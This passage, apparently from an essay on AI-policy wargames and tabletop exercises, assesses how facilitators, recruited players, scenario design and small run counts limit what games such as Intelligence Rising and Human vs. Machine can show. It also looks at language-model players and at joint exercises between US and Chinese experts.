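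Even a specialist on China doesn't know what its leaders privately believe about their own AI programme or which concessions their colleagues would block. Organisers can't supply this knowledge, but they can test how much the result depends on the player by having several people play China in turn and giving each the same American offer. If some accepted it and others refused, a single game wouldn't support conclusions about Beijing.

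### Players who already worry about AI

Intelligence Rising recruited groups by word of mouth, so its players tended to come from circles interested in AI risk. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider advanced AI a serious danger. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

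Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that this expertise makes the players' actions more realistic, which is probably true where the technology is concerned. But a real president may know much less about AI or worry less about it, and would then probably hold out for better terms.

We might therefore expect worried players to agree too easily. If so, the rarity of deals in Intelligence Rising is more discouraging, since even people who wanted an agreement mostly failed to get one. But worried players may also portray leaders as more reckless than real leaders are, because a reckless race is the story they know best. We can't tell from the published accounts which effect is larger.

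RAND can partly answer this objection, since officials and junior analysts gave the same advice about China in Robot Insurgency. But all of them had accepted an invitation to a two-hour exercise about a rogue AI. To find out whether that matters, RAND would have to recruit officials with no particular interest in the subject, perhaps by including the session in another training course.

### Scenarios and facilitators

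The person who writes a scenario decides which solutions come easily to mind. A group that has just learned that a rogue AI is attacking every country will naturally think of cooperation. Players are largely free to propose whatever they like, but people with two hours to settle an emergency don't consider every option. The near-absence of chip deals from published accounts may therefore only mean that few players thought of one. An organiser could check this by giving half of the groups a page of possible offers, including chips in exchange for inspections. If chip deals appeared only in those groups, players in earlier exercises probably overlooked them rather than rejecting them.

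Facilitators have even more influence in a game where they rule on every unusual action. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are unusually frank about this in their study of 43 games of Intelligence Rising. The three facilitators who ran the games also helped to design Intelligence Rising and write the study, and they acknowledge pushing the stories in particular directions, both "explicitly and implicitly". They describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They didn't all handle matters such as nationalisation or the safety of an advanced AI in the same way, which makes their games harder to compare. They also exchanged lessons regularly, so their agreement about a pattern is weaker evidence than three independent accounts would be.

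Some of the other limitations they list concern what the game leaves out. Large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft are players, but small startups, which they credit with the most innovative AI technologies, appear only as outside shocks. They also found it hard to represent the growing role of individuals such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and of companies that release open-source models. This is a serious omission for deal-making, because two governments and two companies can agree on a pause much more easily than two governments and dozens of companies. The players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. The researchers would like teams in other parts of the world to build their own games and compare the results.

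Alexander Saeri led the session in which the three facilitators pooled their observations. He could stop one facilitator from dominating the others, but he couldn't correct a view that all three shared.

### Promises that cost nothing

Players who agree to a pause don't risk losing an election or have to justify the decision to investors, as real politicians and AI executives might. Designers try to give deals consequences within the game, such as the policy action that a treaty uses up in Intelligence Rising, but those consequences end when the exercise does.

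Deals in an exercise are too easy to sign and too easy to break. Attacking is also too easy, because a player who destroys a data centre kills nobody and will not face retaliation the next day. A game may therefore exaggerate both cooperation and war, and adding more players doesn't correct either error. Bringing the same people back for several sessions might help, because they would remember who broke a promise and each would have at least a small reputation to protect.

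### What four, six or 43 runs can show

After-action reports mostly consist of themes drawn from notes. In the 1990s, RAND's researchers raised a fair concern about false precision, but leaving out the numbers doesn't strengthen the evidence and makes it harder for readers to judge how weak it is.

Suppose each run of an exercise has the same chance *p* of ending in a deal, regardless of how the other runs end. The chance that *n* runs all end without a deal is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls below 5% when *p* is above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), so that value is a 95% upper bound on *p* if no run ended in a deal. If every run ended in a deal, the same reasoning gives a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/*n*).

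| Number of runs | If no run had a deal, the chance could be as high as | If every run had a deal, the chance could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 6 | 39% | 61% |
| 43 | 7% | 93% |

Even if four runs produce no deals, a deal could still be more likely than not. Unanimity is hardly more informative. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, but this could happen even if slightly fewer than half of all such groups would want one.

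The formula applies only to an event that could have happened in every run but never did. Groups in RAND's single-government runs couldn't strike a deal with China, so their lack of deals isn't evidence about *p*. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising produced a few agreements to slow down, so the 7% bound doesn't apply to those. It roughly applies to delaying deployment of a finished system over safety concerns, which no team did, but the true bound is a little higher because facilitators didn't offer that option in every game.

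The upper bound rises further because the games weren't independent. Each of the three facilitators ran or helped to run between 15 and 20 of them, and games with the same facilitator probably resemble one another. If each facilitator had run a third of the games alone, and the correlation between games with the same facilitator were 0.2 (an invented figure), the 43 games would contain about as much information as 12 independent ones. The upper bound would then rise from 7% to about 22%. Similar players and a shared rulebook would raise it further.

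Even a thousand independent runs of Two Moonshots would have a more basic weakness, since they would all be samples of the same invented crisis. More runs would show more precisely how people like its participants respond to that story, but not how often real leaders would agree to an entente in a crisis that may look quite different. Organisers would learn more about that by playing ten different scenarios four times each than by playing one scenario 40 times.

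Exercises may also change the behaviour they are meant to predict. An official who has watched late talks collapse in a game may start real talks earlier, in which case the game would have predicted badly even though it prepared the official well.

### A wargame with 48 teams

An organiser can learn more from repeated runs by changing one thing at a time. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did this with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a scenario set in 2026, in which a US carrier strike group faced a large number of Chinese maritime militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid an escalating crisis.

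In the first move, a team recommended how to respond and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had been trained. By the second move, the president had used the weapon, whatever the team had advised, and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The team then had to plan a response to China, whose aim, also assigned at random, was either to escalate or to keep the status quo. The team could choose from 21 actions over the two moves.

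China's attitude affected what the teams did, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. This strengthens the objection to scripted counterparts, because if players respond to what China wants, whoever writes China's aims into the scenario partly determines the result.

The teams' own leanings mattered too. Of the teams that acted aggressively in the first move, 94% were aggressive in the second, compared with 65% of those that had first tried to calm the situation. An organiser who happens to recruit several hawkish teams could therefore get very different results from one who doesn't.

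Random assignment makes these comparisons much more trustworthy than a comparison between Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, which differed in both story and participants. But 48 teams is a small sample. If each side of a comparison has 24 teams and about half of all teams choose a given action, the two sides have to differ by roughly 28 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. The researchers could therefore have missed a moderate effect of the weapon's accuracy.

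With four runs, the method would hardly work. Suppose organisers gave two of the four groups a working back channel, and only those two reached a deal with China. Even if the channel made no difference, both deals would fall in those two groups one time in six.

The wargame doesn't measure bargaining. All the teams were on the American side, and their choices in the first move had no effect on the situation in the second, so nobody could make China an offer and hear the reply. The researchers acknowledge a bias towards the US perspective among the participants. But organisers could use the same design in a multi-party game, randomly deciding which games start with a back channel, an agreed inspection procedure or an early warning, and then counting the deals.

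### Replacing the players with AI

Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play simulated teams in the same wargame, which is less expensive than recruiting 214 experts. They ran 80 games for each version of the instructions. GPT-3.5 matched the human frequencies on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models weren't closer to the humans by this measure.

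In the simulated discussions, the imaginary team members made short statements, rarely disagreed and maintained what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that its players were all strict pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no statistically significant difference to what the players did. The AI Futures Project's two games suggest that human players' beliefs strongly affect whether they make deals, so these models would be bad substitutes for people in an exercise about bargaining.

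All three models are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models reasoned about each other's beliefs and sometimes bluffed. In 21 games, no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

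The results of Payne's games depended heavily on the set-up. Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75%. Every game produced a winner, so the rules may have given the models little reason to look for terms that suited both sides. If an organiser had used these models to represent Washington and Beijing, the result would have looked like stronger evidence against a deal than it was. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

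Cheap AI players could solve the problem of having too few games to draw conclusions from, without making the results any more relevant to real governments. They might be more useful for testing a game before people play it, for instance to find out whether a rule makes every treaty collapse.

### Exercises with Chinese participants

Inviting Chinese participants is the obvious way to avoid relying on outsiders' guesses about how China would act. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which followed a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed tabletop exercises between competitors. Shoker and colleagues thought that rivals could learn about each other's intentions and discover risks that neither had considered. A suitable setting would be a track 2 dialogue, which is an unofficial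 talk between experts, some with close ties to their governments. But they warn that even a simulation can be hard to organise when trust is low, so the countries that most need joint exercises may find them hardest to hold.

American and Chinese experts have held at least one joint exercise. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), an unnamed former senior US official recalls a role-play between two countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land. An error in a weapon's algorithm caused one country to hit the other's plane, killing the pilot. Participants quickly saw that in a tense relationship neither government would believe the strike was an error.

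The new incident channel will face the same problem, and here people from both countries reached the conclusion together. The official believes it made the Chinese participants realise that general principles wouldn't be enough. The group then worked on standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. Neither government was likely to let the other's investigators in, so each would need some other reason to trust that its rival would find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of use until it was fixed.

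The account comes from one American official, who says the exercise was partly meant to prove this point, and DefenseScoop includes no Chinese version. Still, an American playing China could not have supplied the same evidence, and would probably not have improvised another exchange the American official remembers. In it, a Chinese official suggested that a 75% safety level would do and, when the Americans objected, asked, perhaps jokingly, whether the consequence was "one dead American".

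The former US official also credits such talks with helping to get AI onto the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023. People who spend time on unofficial diplomacy have an interest in believing that it helps. But former officials did brief their old colleagues, so a joint exercise may influence real negotiations even if it doesn't predict their outcome.

The China-US Focus commentary *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) singles out these simulations as especially valuable. But it doubts the value of a hotline for AI incidents, because earlier crisis channels between the two countries have had problems. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Players who ask for a back channel usually assume that somebody will answer. A game with a Chinese team could test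 this assumption if the team were free not to answer.

Other dialogues have been closer to seminars, including one that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) runs with the Brookings Institution. According to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), nearly 40 people met in Munich for three discussion sessions, the first on terminology. Terminology matters in such talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who took part in the dialogue that DefenseScoop describes, said the two sides had been talking past each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote their definitions down. Negotiators would also have to agree on a definition of whatever a pause was meant to stop.

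CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, also held four dialogues between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes the two scenarios they analysed. One involves a military AI system at sea that misidentifies civilian vessels, and the other concerns responsibility for AI-enabled weapons in a land conflict. Participants noted that countries lacked standard procedures for communicating after such an incident, and they favoured building confidence in stages. The summary gives no counts and describes no bargaining between teams. At a fifth meeting in February 2026, the experts discussed the misuse of advanced AI by non-state actors (CISS, 2026).

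China hosted a tabletop exercise on 24 August 2026, a month before the two governments promised an incident channel. About 40 people from government, business and research in a dozen economies met in Dalian, alongside a meeting of senior officials from APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies (Luo and Miailhe, 2026). They worked in two taskforces through three rounds. The exercise tested whether they would know whom to call when an AI-related disruption crossed borders. This is useful practice, but it is more a test of coordination between governments that want to help each other than of bargaining between rivals.

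Confidentiality helps to explain why the public knows so little about joint exercises. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, recommends keeping secret who said what so that participants can speak freely. It also recommends making sure participants understand the limits of each other's influence, since an expert who speaks in favour of a pause can't commit a government or company to one.

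Organisers could publish more without naming anybody, such as how many offers the teams made, what the terms were and how many the other side accepted. But with only two teams, these figures would reveal which country had refused, so the organisers would probably have to combine the results of several exercises.
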